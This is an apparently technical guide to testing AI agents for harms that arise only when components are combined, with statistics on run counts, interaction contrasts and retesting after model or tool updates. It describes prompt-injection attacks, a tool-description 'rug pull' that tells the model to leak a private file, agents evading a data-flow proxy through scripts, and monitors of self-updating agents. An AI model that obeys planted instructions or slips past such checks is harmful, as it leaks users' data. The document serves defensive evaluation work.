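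Bliss independence, which pharmacologists use for drugs that act separately, assumes that each component has its own independent chance of causing harm, so a run is safe only if neither component causes harm. When rates are low, its predictions are close to those of addition. For components with rates of 2% and 3%, it predicts a combined rate of 4.94% instead of 5%. The difference can be large when rates are high. With a baseline of zero and rates of 40% and 50%, addition predicts 90% and Bliss independence predicts 70%. If the tester observes 80%, the contrast is −10 points and the Bliss excess is +10 points, so the components appear to make each other worse by the second measure but not by the first. A tester should therefore publish the four rates along with whichever measure they prefer. Bliss independence is the safer choice when the single rates are high, because addition can predict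 impossible rates above 100%.

For three components the contrast is:

p(ABC) − p(AB) − p(AC) − p(BC) + p(A) + p(B) + p(C) − p(0)

The three-way contrast removes the effects of single components and pairs, so it can be zero even when the full set is dangerous. Suppose A and B together do harm in 30% of runs, adding C makes no difference, and all the other rates are zero. Then p(ABC) and p(AB) are both 30%, and the contrast is zero.

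*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) tested all eight combinations of three factors: pressure to finish the task, a conversation summary that left out the agent's prohibitions, and a tool that could break those prohibitions. It used five models and 1,200 runs, 150 per combination. No agent broke a prohibition when the tool was unavailable, and few did when the tool was available but the prohibitions were still in the context. The violation rate reached 55% when the faulty summary and the tool were both present, so nearly all of the effect came from the interaction between them.

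The paper's term "loss of control" makes the result sound more surprising than it is, since an agent can hardly obey a rule that is no longer in its context. But the result suggests a simple fix, which is to keep the prohibitions in the summaries. In a further comparison, agents committed no violations when the summaries kept the prohibitions, but committed violations in 87% of runs when the summaries dropped them.

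### Applying the measures to SCR-Bench

The table applies these measures to four results from Xie and colleagues. For capability flow, "before" is the acting skill alone, and the change equals the interaction contrast because the other two isolated arms were at zero. The trust-transfer and related-context tests had no separate arm for each component, so their changes are plain risk differences.

| Test and host model | Before | After | Change | Ratio |
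|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow, GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | +46.5 points | 30 |
| Capability flow, Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | −0.4 points | 0.8 |
| Trust transfer, Opus 4.6 | 0 of 401 | 101 of 401 | +25.2 points | No finite value |
| Related context, GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 7.1% | −2.4 points | 0.75 |

GPT-5.5's contrast of 46.5 points has a 95% margin of about 4 points if all 750 runs per arm are independent, and about 8 points if the five runs of each case always end the same way. The interaction is very large either way. For Opus 4.6, capability flow changed by about three runs out of 750. This is no evidence of an interaction, although a real rise of about a point could still fit the data.

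GPT-5.4's small fall is harder to interpret. In the 52 cases that met the stricter criteria, related context raised its risky approvals from 4.2% to 13.1%. If those cases are part of the full 118 and the rates come from the same runs, risky approvals in the other 66 cases must have fallen from about 14% to about 2%. Two substantial effects in opposite directions would then mostly cancel out in the average, and a developer whose users mostly bring tasks like the 52 would be wrong to find that average reassuring.

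### Why drug-style ratios fail near zero

Drug researchers can classify inhibitors by ratio because a volunteer who has taken midazolam always has some of it in the blood. An agent's harm rate without the second component can be exactly zero, which makes the ratio undefined. Opus 4.6 installed the harmful skill in none of 401 trials without an endorsement. Its true rate without one could be anything from zero to about 0.75%, so the true ratio could be about 30 or about 30,000.

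Statisticians sometimes add half an event to each count to avoid dividing by zero. For Opus 4.6, this gives a ratio of 203, but adding a tenth of an event gives 1,011, so the ratio depends mostly on the correction. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites work showing that valid inference about ratios is still possible when one arm has no events, but is delicate in small samples.

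Ratios are also unreliable when the baseline is only slightly above zero. GPT-5.5 did harm in about 12 of 750 runs with the acting skill alone and about 361 with both skills, a ratio of 30. With six harmful runs for the acting skill alone, the ratio would have been 60, and with one it would have been 361. Even with one, the difference in harm rates would have risen only from 46.5 to 48 percentage points. AI testers should therefore base decisions on differences in percentage points and treat ratios as a supplement.

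### Matched variants

A contrast is informative only if the arms differ in nothing except the components. *Unsafe Only in Combination* introduces CCL-Bench, a protocol that converts tasks from existing agent-security benchmarks into matched variants. Among other things, it estimates the extra risk when untrusted text, private data and an outside channel occur together (Willison's lethal trifecta).

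Three conditions that can each be present or absent give eight variants of a task. For example, an agent might have to summarize an inbox. One email contains either a planted instruction or a harmless message of the same length. Another contains either a customer's bank details or a dummy record with the same layout. The agent has either a tool that sends email or one that only saves drafts. If the request and the rest of the inbox stay the same, the three-way contrast isolates the harm that needs all three conditions.

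The dummy record serves the same purpose as the harmless stand-in tools described earlier. It also lets the tester count how often the agent sends a record regardless of whether it is sensitive. An agent that sends sensitive and dummy records equally often isn't recognizing private data.

### How many runs a clean result needs

If the true harm rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all avoid harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

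p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent causes no harm in n test runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its harm rate at about 3/n, so 300 clean runs exclude a rate above about 1%. For an agent with ten optional components, testing all 45 pairs at 300 runs each takes 13,500 runs. Testing each component alone and the agent with no optional components adds 3,300 more. Excluding a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs per pair, or 135,000 for all 45 pairs.

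A pair can fail this test even if its true rate is well below the limit. At a true rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 runs without harm. If one harm occurs, the tester can extend the test to about 470 runs instead of rejecting the pair, because a single harm in that many runs also excludes a rate above 1%. The tester should write down this rule before testing, since adding runs until the result looks acceptable weakens the 95% guarantee.

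Smaller differences between two arms take more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%, a tester needs about 280 runs per arm, but a rise from 1% to 2% needs about 2,300 per arm. The free software library described in *evalci* (2026) does this calculation and can allow for tasks that are hard in both arms. An interaction contrast needs more runs because it combines the noise of four arms. If every arm is near 30%, detecting a 10-point contrast takes about 2,600 runs in total, roughly four times as many as detecting a 10-point difference between two arms.

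*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any given scoring rule and maximum number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which finding zero harms isn't informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter scoring rule can help because it counts more events. For example, attempts to send a confidential file are more frequent than completed leaks, so a tester could count every attempt, including those the sandbox blocks. Extra runs help much less if the model recognizes the test and follows a special policy for it, because every run then reflects that same policy.

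A reported rate of 0% also means little without the number of runs. It could mean no harms in 20 runs or, after rounding, four harms in 1,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that even when developers state totals in their published safety results, they count different things. One Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while a Gemini report counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. A test report should give the number of tasks, the number of runs of each, and the number of runs that ended in harm.

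### Repeated comparisons

If a tester compares 45 pairs at the usual 5% significance level and none of them interacts, about two will appear to interact by chance. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%.

Holm's method controls this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the pairs it flags. The evalci library applies either method to every comparison the tester ran, which prevents testers from correcting only for the ones they chose to report.

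In safety testing, a missed leak is usually worse than a false alarm, and both corrections make real interactions harder to detect. A sensible compromise is to flag pairs without applying a correction, then retest the flagged pairs with fresh runs. Retesting four pairs with 300 new runs in each of the four arms takes at most 4,800 runs, and chance will rarely produce the same result twice.

Clean results have a similar problem. If all 45 pairs had a true harm rate of just over 1%, about two of them would still show no harm in 300 runs each. When some pairs have caused harm, a tester who wants to be 95% sure that every clean pair has a true harm rate below 1% needs about 680 runs of each pair, or 30,600 in all.

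No correction is necessary if none of the 45 pairs produces harm in testing. With no harm in 13,500 independent runs, the evidence is strong enough to conclude that the 45 rates add up to less than about 1%. This is much tighter than the 45% total that 45 separate limits of 1% would allow.

### Runs that share a task

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same task tend to end the same way. Suppose the 300 runs cover 30 tasks, with ten runs each. If the agent always behaves identically on a given task, the tester has only 30 independent observations, and a clean result excludes only rates above about 10%.

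Most agents fall somewhere in between. With m runs of each task and a correlation ρ between runs of the same task, the effective number of runs is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same task, 300 runs provide about as much information as 107 independent runs. If none of them shows the harm, the test rules out rates above about 2.8%. For ruling out rare harms, 300 tasks with one run each are therefore better than 30 tasks with ten runs each.

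*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a way to adjust the margin of error without guessing the correlation. If s is the score of one run, s̄ is the average, and SE is the ordinary standard error, then:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs of the same task. If those runs tend to agree, the sum is positive and the margin grows. This adjustment matters in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Correct margins would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

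The clustered formula fails when no harms occur, because every score equals the average and the standard error is zero. Resampling the data has the same flaw, since samples drawn from 300 safe runs can't include a harmful one. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) warns that such a result is not evidence of zero risk. A tester with a clean result should use the rule of three, first with the number of runs and then with the number of tasks, and report both limits.

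The same paper shows how to calculate a contrast when all four arms use the same tasks. The method calculates the contrast for each task and averages the results. To find the margin of error, it resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's four outcomes together so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't inflate the margin.

### Small risks across many paths

Suppose each path through an agent's components has a 0.1% chance of leading to harm in a given month. If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one of N paths leads to harm that month is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

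| Number of paths | At least one harm, if independent | Possible range without that assumption | Expected number of harmful paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4.4% | 0.1% to 4.5% | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% to 100% | 1 |

The range is wide because the paths might all cause harm in the same month or never in the same month. The expected number of harmful paths is the same whether or not the paths are independent, so it is more reliable for planning.

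Independence is rarely a realistic assumption for agents, because a host model that obeys one planted instruction will probably obey another. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) measures how far one kind of error is from independence in ChainCaps, a system that tracks where each piece of data may go and relies on a label for every tool. If one label wrongly lets confidential data leave the organization, the whole set of tools is vulnerable.

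In a simulated set of 200 tools, 60 of which handle confidential data, labels with an 8% error rate still block 92% of attacks. But if the errors are independent, the set has at least one opening for attack 99% of the time. Karunanithi then had 15 language models write labels and found that a model that mislabelled one tool tended to mislabel others. With errors clustered this way, the 60 labels were equivalent to about five independent decisions, and the chance of an opening was 35%. Sets with an opening had about 14 wrong labels on average, compared with five when errors were independent.

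The independence formula therefore overstated how often anything goes wrong and understated how much goes wrong at once. The estimate of five decisions depends on the mix of models, 12 of which were small. Even so, a further test on 114 real tools had similar results. The models' labels blocked 89% of attacks, but nine of the 15 models left at least one opening, while the formula predicted openings for nearly all of them. An agent or attacker would still have to find and use an opening to cause an incident.

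### Whether an official limit exists

A drug company without better data can use M12's default range for changes in exposure. Xie and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues and Karunanithi all report rates for agents without comparing them with an official limit. A standards body or regulator may still have set one, so a developer should check the rules for its own sector before choosing a limit.

In a joint official test, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its Korean counterpart examined whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding. They looked at five kinds of risk, including failure to recognize that a password is sensitive and failure to distinguish internal from external audiences. The aim was to find out whether agents could handle sensitive data reliably, not how much extra harm a combination may cause.

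Other schemes rate the agent as a whole. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a proposal, not an official standard, gives a typical tool-using agent an average score of 2.08 and places it in the high-risk tier, mainly because the agent can reach many systems and data can leave it in many ways. The tier can help a developer decide how much testing an agent needs, but not which of 45 pairs to remove, because the score describes the type of agent rather than the behaviour of a particular pair.

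### An illustrative decision table

If no external limit exists, a developer can set one based on how severe the harm is and whether it can be undone. The numbers below are invented to show the method and are not recommendations. The last column is calculated using the rule of three.

| Worst plausible outcome | Can someone undo it? | Highest acceptable harm rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
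| Minor: a file saved in the wrong folder | Yes | 5% | 60 |
| Moderate: a cancelled meeting | Yes, with some effort | 1% | 300 |
| Moderate: a private detail sent to a colleague | No | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Severe: customer records sent to a stranger | No | 0.01% | 30,000 |

The tester should compare the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval for p(AB), not with the interaction contrast. If one component causes harm in 30% of runs with or without the other, the contrast is zero but the pair is still unacceptable. The contrast is useful afterwards, when the developer decides whether to replace one component or keep the two apart.

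Opus 4.5's result for capability flow was 0.0% in 750 runs. A single harmful run would have appeared as 0.1%, so there were none. The upper bound on the true rate is 0.4% if the runs are independent and about 2% if the five runs of each case always agree. The pair would meet the 5% limit either way, but it would meet the 1% limit only if the runs were largely independent, and 750 runs are too few to show that it meets the 0.1% limit.

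Testing is impractical for the last row, since 45 pairs would take 1.35 million runs. For severe and irreversible harm, developers should prevent the outcome by design and use tests to check that the prevention works.

How often the risky situation arises also matters. Xie and colleagues built every capability-flow case around a harmful path, so 48.1% isn't the share of ordinary tasks that would end in harm. If one task in 1,000 resembled those cases, GPT-5.5 would do harm in about 0.05% of all tasks. For an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day, that is about five incidents a day. A developer should set the limit in the same unit as its measurement, either per risky task or per ordinary task, because the two rates differ by a factor of 1,000 in this example.

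### Refusing or separating components

The simplest response to a bad test result is to refuse the combination. Refusing by general rule instead of by test result can severely limit which tools an agent can use. In the strict mode of Schneider and colleagues' screen, the policy for sending email was incompatible with all 15 other policies, so an agent that could send email couldn't use a tool governed by any of them. The screen blocked 95 pairs of policies, 44 of them only because the two policies covered data of different sensitivity.

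Schneider and colleagues argue that a company can recover from too much restriction but not from too little. Their argument is persuasive for a leak of customer records but much less so for a misplaced file. Employees who can't do their work with the approved agent may also switch to an untested one.

Running the components in separate sessions, with nothing passing between them, takes fewer resources. Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting a long workflow into shorter chains and checking each one. Separation doesn't help when the user's task, such as emailing a summary of a report, requires both components.

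Separation can even make an agent more useful. Once an agent has read a restricted file, ChainCaps treats anything the agent writes later as if it might contain the file's contents, so restrictions build up. Jiang and colleagues found that clearing these restrictions between tasks reduced wrongful blocks on difficult legitimate tasks from 45% to 20%. One in five of these tasks still failed, which is a substantial problem for users who need to do them.

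### Limiting data flows

A developer can also keep all the components and block only dangerous transfers between them. *Unsafe Only in Combination* proposes CAPSPLIT-IB, which represents each dangerous combination as one link joining several capabilities, much like Spera's AND rule. When a tool call would complete such a combination, the system searches for the least disruptive change that makes the call safe. Across tasks from three benchmarks, CAPSPLIT-IB reduced the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%.

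That removes about 96% of successful attacks, but 118 in every 10,000 attempts would still succeed, more than 100 times the illustrative limit for severe harm. The paper also claims better performance than defences based on data flow when the right action depends on context. This comparison doesn't measure how much useful work an agent loses relative to having no defence, and the abstract gives no figure for this.

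ChainCaps has better evidence on how much its protection slows agents or interferes with legitimate work. Across five host models, it cut the attack success rate from 25–68% to at most 4.8%, while agents completed 96–100% of legitimate tasks. It added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each tool call. For Qwen 3.5, no attack succeeded in 168 runs, but these covered only 56 tasks, so the true rate could be about 5% if repeated runs of a task always give the same result. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent wrote a script to run later, passed data through command-line programs, or followed planted instructions. The ChainCaps proxy sits between the agent and its tools, so it can't detect data moving inside a script or the command line.

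These results depend on good labels, as a separate test showed:

| Labels | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

Bad labels were worse on both counts, so accepting more risk did not increase usefulness. The attack percentages are exact elevenths, so the test may have used as few as 11 attacks. If so, a measured blocking rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 76%. The gap between expert and naive labels is too large for this uncertainty to matter, but the gap between expert and checklist labels could come from a single attack.

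Karunanithi's experiment suggests that a capable model can draft the labels, which would reduce the work of producing them. When the prompt included the organization's rules, three leading models together made one serious error in 279 decisions on the real tools. Two small models made 155 of the 175 errors across all 15 models. Someone still has to check the drafts, because the leading models' one serious error left an opening in its set of labels, even though the labels blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

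The check should cover every way data can leave. In one of Karunanithi's simulations, a test that tried only web requests found openings in 30% of the 200-tool sets, while one that also tried email and files found them in 99%.

### Approval and retesting

A developer can require approval before each irreversible action. ChainCaps supports this with a signed token that lifts a restriction once, for one specific request and the data behind it, so an agent allowed to email one report can't use the same token to email another. The approver should be a person or a check that doesn't read the agent's context, because Xie and colleagues' trust-transfer results show how easily a reassuring message from one component can change an agent's decision.

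Approval takes people's time and becomes less effective when they see too many requests. If an agent sends 200 emails a day and each one needs approval, the approver will probably stop reading them carefully. Asking for approval only when an email would send restricted data outside the organization might reduce the requests to a handful a day, but this requires restricted data to be labeled accurately.

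Simpler controls vary widely in cost. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) tested four of them in four small scenarios:

| Control | Unsafe runs without it | Effect on unsafe runs | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter list of allowed tools | 40% | None observed | +36 seconds |
| Filtering of content the agent reads | 90% | 44% fewer | +54 minutes |
| Removing secrets from the environment, or checking actions against a policy | 100% | None observed | +23 seconds, or −3.5 minutes |

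The policy check saved time because the agent made fewer exploratory calls. Only the shorter tool list reduced task success, by 10%. The baseline rates are all consistent with ten runs per scenario. If that was the number, "none observed" rules out only rates above about 26%.

Developers often stack several safeguards, but multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose harm requires two safeguards to fail, and each has passed 300 tests without a failure. The upper limit on each failure rate is then 3/300, or 1%, and multiplying the two limits gives 0.01%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound by Bishop and Povyakalo that doesn't assume independence. It effectively adds the tests together, giving 3/600, or 0.5%, which is 50 times higher. The higher figure is the right one if the same planted instruction could defeat both safeguards,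 for example because both rely on the same language model.

Whatever the response, the developer has to run the combination again with the change in place, using the same arms and including legitimate tasks to measure how much the change interferes with them. The tasks that revealed the problem aren't enough, since a fix may work only on those. If the developer tries ten fixes and keeps the one with the fewest harmful runs, part of its advantage is probably luck, so the developer should measure the final harm rate on new tasks that weren't used to choose the fix.

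## How long a test result stays valid

A test result describes one configuration of components, host model, and the contents of context and memory at the time. Unlike a drug, an agent can change within days of a test. Even if nothing changes, a second test may give a different harm rate.

There are four sources of instability, and a tester can measure each by varying one thing and keeping the rest fixed:

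| Source of instability | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between identical runs | Nothing | Everything |
| Context or memory | The text or stored notes available to the agent | Components, host model, harness |
| A changed component | Old and new versions of that component | Host model, memory, other components |
| A new host model | Old and new models | Components, memory, harness |

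Testers need to repeat identical runs on the old version before comparing it with an updated one. A rise in the rate of harm from 4% to 7% after an update is little evidence that the update increased harm if two batches of runs on the old version differ by just as much.

### Variation between identical runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that an agent's score from a single pass through a benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences led to different strategies.

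The analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) implies that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine passes through a 500-task benchmark, while detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Halving the difference a tester wants to detect quadruples the number of passes needed.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in scores came from noise between runs rather than differences between configurations. The study measured task performance, but the same randomness can determine whether an agent does something harmful.

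An average score can stay steady while results on individual tasks vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one configuration whose overall quality scores had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the total. A safety tester should therefore keep the results for each task, because the agent may leak a file in one of the unstable tasks.

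Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three runs from the same starting state had scores ranging from 0 to 0.679.

Testers can check their comparison method by running one configuration twice and comparing the two batches as if they were different versions. If the method often reports a significant change, it is faulty, probably because it treats repeated runs of one task as independent.

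### Changes in context and memory

Context alone could change an agent's decisions in the authorization-confusion cases that Xie and colleagues built for SCR-Bench. Replacing unrelated text with a related task description raised the rate of risky approvals from 47.3% to 81.9% for Kimi-K2 and from 10.0% to 30.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GLM-5.1's rate fell slightly, from 10.5% to 8.9%.

A harm rate measured in a short, clean context may not hold in a long conversation. The tester can check whether it does by running the same tasks after several different openings, including long ones taken from realistic work.

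Memory needs a separate test because it builds up. An agent with no stored notes at release may have hundreds three months later. The tester can simulate a few months of use, save copies of the memory at intervals, and run the same tasks from each copy. If the agent does more harm with later copies, removing half of the notes at a time will help find the ones responsible.

### When approved updates add up

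The self-updating agents that Zhang and colleagues studied change more than their memory, a process the researchers call harness evolution. In their example, an agent follows a rule that everyone in an authorized group may use the bank accounts on a list. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the list. Each update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account. A reviewer who approved Bob on Monday could not have considered an account that was added on Thursday.

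To look for such failures, the researchers put four existing self-improvement methods, one each for memory, prompts, skills and tools, into a single harness. They fixed the list of pairs before seeing the combined results, so they couldn't select pairs they already knew would fail.

They then ran the usual four arms for each pair. The first three arms ruled out 443 of the 600 pairs in the banking environment and 171 of 182 in Agent-SafetyBench, but only 119 of 1,362 in Agent Security Bench. Of the remaining pairs, 43 failed in the combined arm, 22 of them in the banking environment. The researchers counted a failure only if records such as tool calls and environment changes showed that it depended on both updates.

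Zhang and colleagues don't present their failure rates as estimates for deployed agents. Like the banking triples, the 600 banking pairs involve very few updates, because they consist of only ten distinct pairs repeated across versions of one task.

Checking every new combination soon becomes impractical. Suppose an agent has *n* stored items in each of three groups: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. The number of combinations that take items from at least two groups, with at most one from each, is:

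3n² + n³

Ten items per group give 1,300 combinations, and each additional memory item adds (1 + 10)² − 1 = 120 more.

The researchers compared four ways of dealing with this. In the banking environment, the results were:

| Method | Extra test runs per update | Failures left, of 22 | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest the whole harness | 1,200 | 6 | 77 seconds |
| Retest selected behaviour | 114 | 8 | 34 seconds |
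| Monitor likely interactions during use | 82 | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Check every action during use | None | 1 | 104 seconds |

Retesting the whole harness left more than a quarter of the failures because a retest reveals only the interactions that its tasks trigger. The monitor, Zhang and colleagues' own method, records combinations of updates that have interacted or might interact. When every update in a recorded combination is active, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. It checked only about a third of the actions.

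The monitor would probably do worse outside the experiment, because its safety check used the benchmark's own definition of a violation, and developers have no such definition for unexpected harms. It is also unclear how much the monitor reduces the agents' usefulness. Agents with the monitor completed the task in 59% of the banking pairs, but the comparison doesn't include agents without any safeguard.

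### Components that change after approval

A publisher can also change a component without telling its users. *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to the protocol, describes a "rug pull", in which a server gains trust and then changes its tool descriptions, its code or the address it connects to. It adds that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Since the host model reads the descriptions, a publisher could leave the tool's code unchanged and add one sentence instructing the model to include the contents of a private file in every request.

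Changes of some kind are common. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public MCP registry and found 8,900 servers with more than one published version:

- 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network addresses between versions.
- 36.4% had changed their description.
- 4.2%, or 370 servers, had moved a network address to a different host while keeping the same name.

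This count covers only the descriptions of whole servers. The registry doesn't record descriptions of individual tools, so it doesn't show when those changed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked individual tools and found that publishers had later modified 32.5% of the initial ones and withdrawn another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks, so a tester may not be able to repeat an old test.

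Most of these changes are probably not malicious. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, although a search for text patterns would miss disguised ones. But a well-meant change can still create an interaction. For example, a clearer description might lead the agent to use a tool more often, including alongside a tool it shouldn't be combined with.

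The clearest documented change is in a tool's responses, not its description. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saved the responses of 59 tools on 16 real servers, sent the same requests again over eleven weeks, and scored the difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation went from 0.10 to 1.00 within 55 days, while its recorded version number stayed the same. Two other tools on the same server stayed at 0.

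Seven of the 59 tools changed in total. Three were weather tools with legitimate new content. Another three changed after being reinstalled, again with the same version numbers, because their software accepted a range of versions of another package. The researchers found no evidence of malice.

If each tool has a 7 in 59 chance of changing over eleven weeks, an agent with ten tools has about a 72% chance that at least one will change. The true figure may be lower because several of the observed changes had a common cause, but a tester should still expect changes within a few months.

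### Replacing the host model

SCR-Bench includes three pairs of successive models, which makes it possible to see whether results carry over from one version to the next. The table gives harm rates for the older and newer model in each pair:

| Test | Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | GLM-5 → 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow, ordinary task | 0.0% → 1.3% | 4.4% → 48.1% | 26.4% → 25.5% |
| Trust transfer, with endorsement | 100% → 25.19% | No comparison | No comparison |
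| Risky approvals, unrelated text | 8.7% → 2.0% | 9.5% → 2.9% | 20.1% → 10.5% |
| Risky approvals, stronger advice | 13.1% → 17.6% | 7.3% → 17.6% | 52.9% → 17.4% |

The newer Opus model was far less likely to install a harmful skill after an endorsement, but the newer GPT model was about 11 times as likely to complete a harmful capability flow. These differences are too large to be noise. A developer who had approved a pair of skills on GPT-5.4 and then upgraded would have had a serious problem even though the skills had not changed.

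The two rows on risky approvals show why a test without the advisory skill isn't enough. With unrelated text, GPT-5.5 approved fewer risky requests than GPT-5.4 and looked safer. After the stronger advice, it approved more than twice as many. Opus shows the same pattern, but its rise from 13.1% to 17.6% is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues had to switch models partway through their study of skill combinations. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4 made no download attempts in nine direct requests, but it then went out of service. In May, the researchers used Opus 4.7 instead, and it made the download call in eight of nine trials.

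The agent was also isolated from the user's general settings in the second round, so two things had changed. Haiku and Sonnet behaved much the same in both rounds, so the settings probably don't explain the difference, but nobody can run Opus 4 again to check. Developers should therefore run the new and old models on the same tasks during the same period, while the old one is still available.

A provider may also change a model without changing its name. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent sends 93% of customer requests to the right team on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent model update. The company finds out only when customers complain. Comparing two batches of about 45 test requests each would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large, so a routine check could be quite small.

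### Detecting changes

The developer should record the exact version of every component, including the packages it depends on, and turn off automatic updates. Saving a complete copy of the installed software also prevents the changes that reinstalling it can introduce. The host model should be specified by a dated version name, because a general name may later refer to a different model. These steps don't prevent changes to a tool that runs on somebody else's server.

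At approval, the developer hashes everything the host model reads about a tool: its name, its description and the inputs it accepts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character of the text almost certainly changes the code. The harness recalculates the hash whenever it loads the tool and blocks the tool if the codes differ. This takes almost no time, but it doesn't show whether a change matters, and it would have missed the change in the Amazon documentation tool.

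**Saved responses.** To detect changes in behaviour, Chen and colleagues save a tool's responses to a set of test inputs at approval and later compare new responses with them. If a change affects a fraction φ of inputs, the chance that at least one of *m* random inputs reveals it is:

1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ

If a change affects 5% of inputs, 32 test inputs have about an 81% chance of revealing it, and 59 have about a 95% chance. The test inputs must be safe to run, so a tool that deletes files has to be tested in a sandbox.

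The researchers tested the method on 16 tasks in which altered tools returned wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour. The agent's task success score was 100% with or without the wrong values, so a developer who monitored only task success would not have noticed the errors.

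*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, recommends tying each approval to the exact content approved and also rechecking every component periodically. It found that choosing what to recheck by past changes misses too many new changes. Past changes are still a reasonable warning sign, since Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding.

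### What to retest

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that runs automatically after certain changes: a new model or provider, new prompt templates, a new method of ranking search results, or a major update to the documents the system uses. The developer compares the results with earlier ones and then accepts the change or reverses it. An agent with interchangeable components needs a longer list:

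| Trigger | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New host model | All pairs, each component alone, no components, the full set |
| New harness, standing instructions or permissions | The same |
| New component version, description or server address | Pairs with that component, the component alone, the full set |
| Large growth in memory or documents | The small repeat set, from a recent copy of the memory |
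| No known change | The small repeat set, on a regular schedule |

Take the earlier agent with ten optional components, which form 45 pairs. If component A changes, the tester has to rerun the nine pairs that include A. The other 36 pairs don't contain it, so their results still stand. If the host model changes, all 45 pairs need a rerun, because the model takes part in every one of them. At 300 runs per set, the costs are:

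| Sets to run | Component A changes | Host model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 9 | 45 |
| Components alone | 1 | 10 |
| No optional components | 0 | 1 |
| Full set of ten | 1 | 1 |
| Total runs | 3,300 | 17,100 |

The full set is on both lists because A's description is in the context whenever A is installed, and could change how the agent uses B and C. For the same reason, larger sets could fail even if all nine pairs pass. A belongs to 36 of the 120 possible triples, and the tester should rerun any of those that looked suspicious before. If two components change, 17 pairs are affected, not 18, because one pair contains both.

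When the host model changes, it makes sense to start with the pairs that the static screen flagged or that caused harm before. If one of these exceeds the limit, the developer can reject the upgrade without paying for the remaining runs. If they all pass, the other pairs still need testing, because GPT-5.4's low rate for capability flow did not predict GPT-5.5's higher one.

The small repeat set gives early warning of problems between full tests. It should include every task that has caused harm, tasks whose results varied across identical runs, and a few ordinary tasks for each main use of the agent. Suppose it has 20 tasks, each run five times. Even if all 100 runs are independent, a clean result rules out only harm rates above about 3%, so it can't renew an approval that required 3,000 clean runs.

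Past incidents can supply some of the tests. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to record an agent's run, then replay some parts from the recording while other parts run live with new code. A developer can replay the model's old decisions and check whether a new safeguard would have blocked the harm. In a trial with six recorded failures, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code every time. These replays used simulated models, and a recording of an old model's decisions can't show what a new model would decide.

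### Limited release with a stopping rule

A changed agent should go through a limited release, as a new one does. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions helps separate the effect of the change from the effects of anything else that happens during the same weeks.

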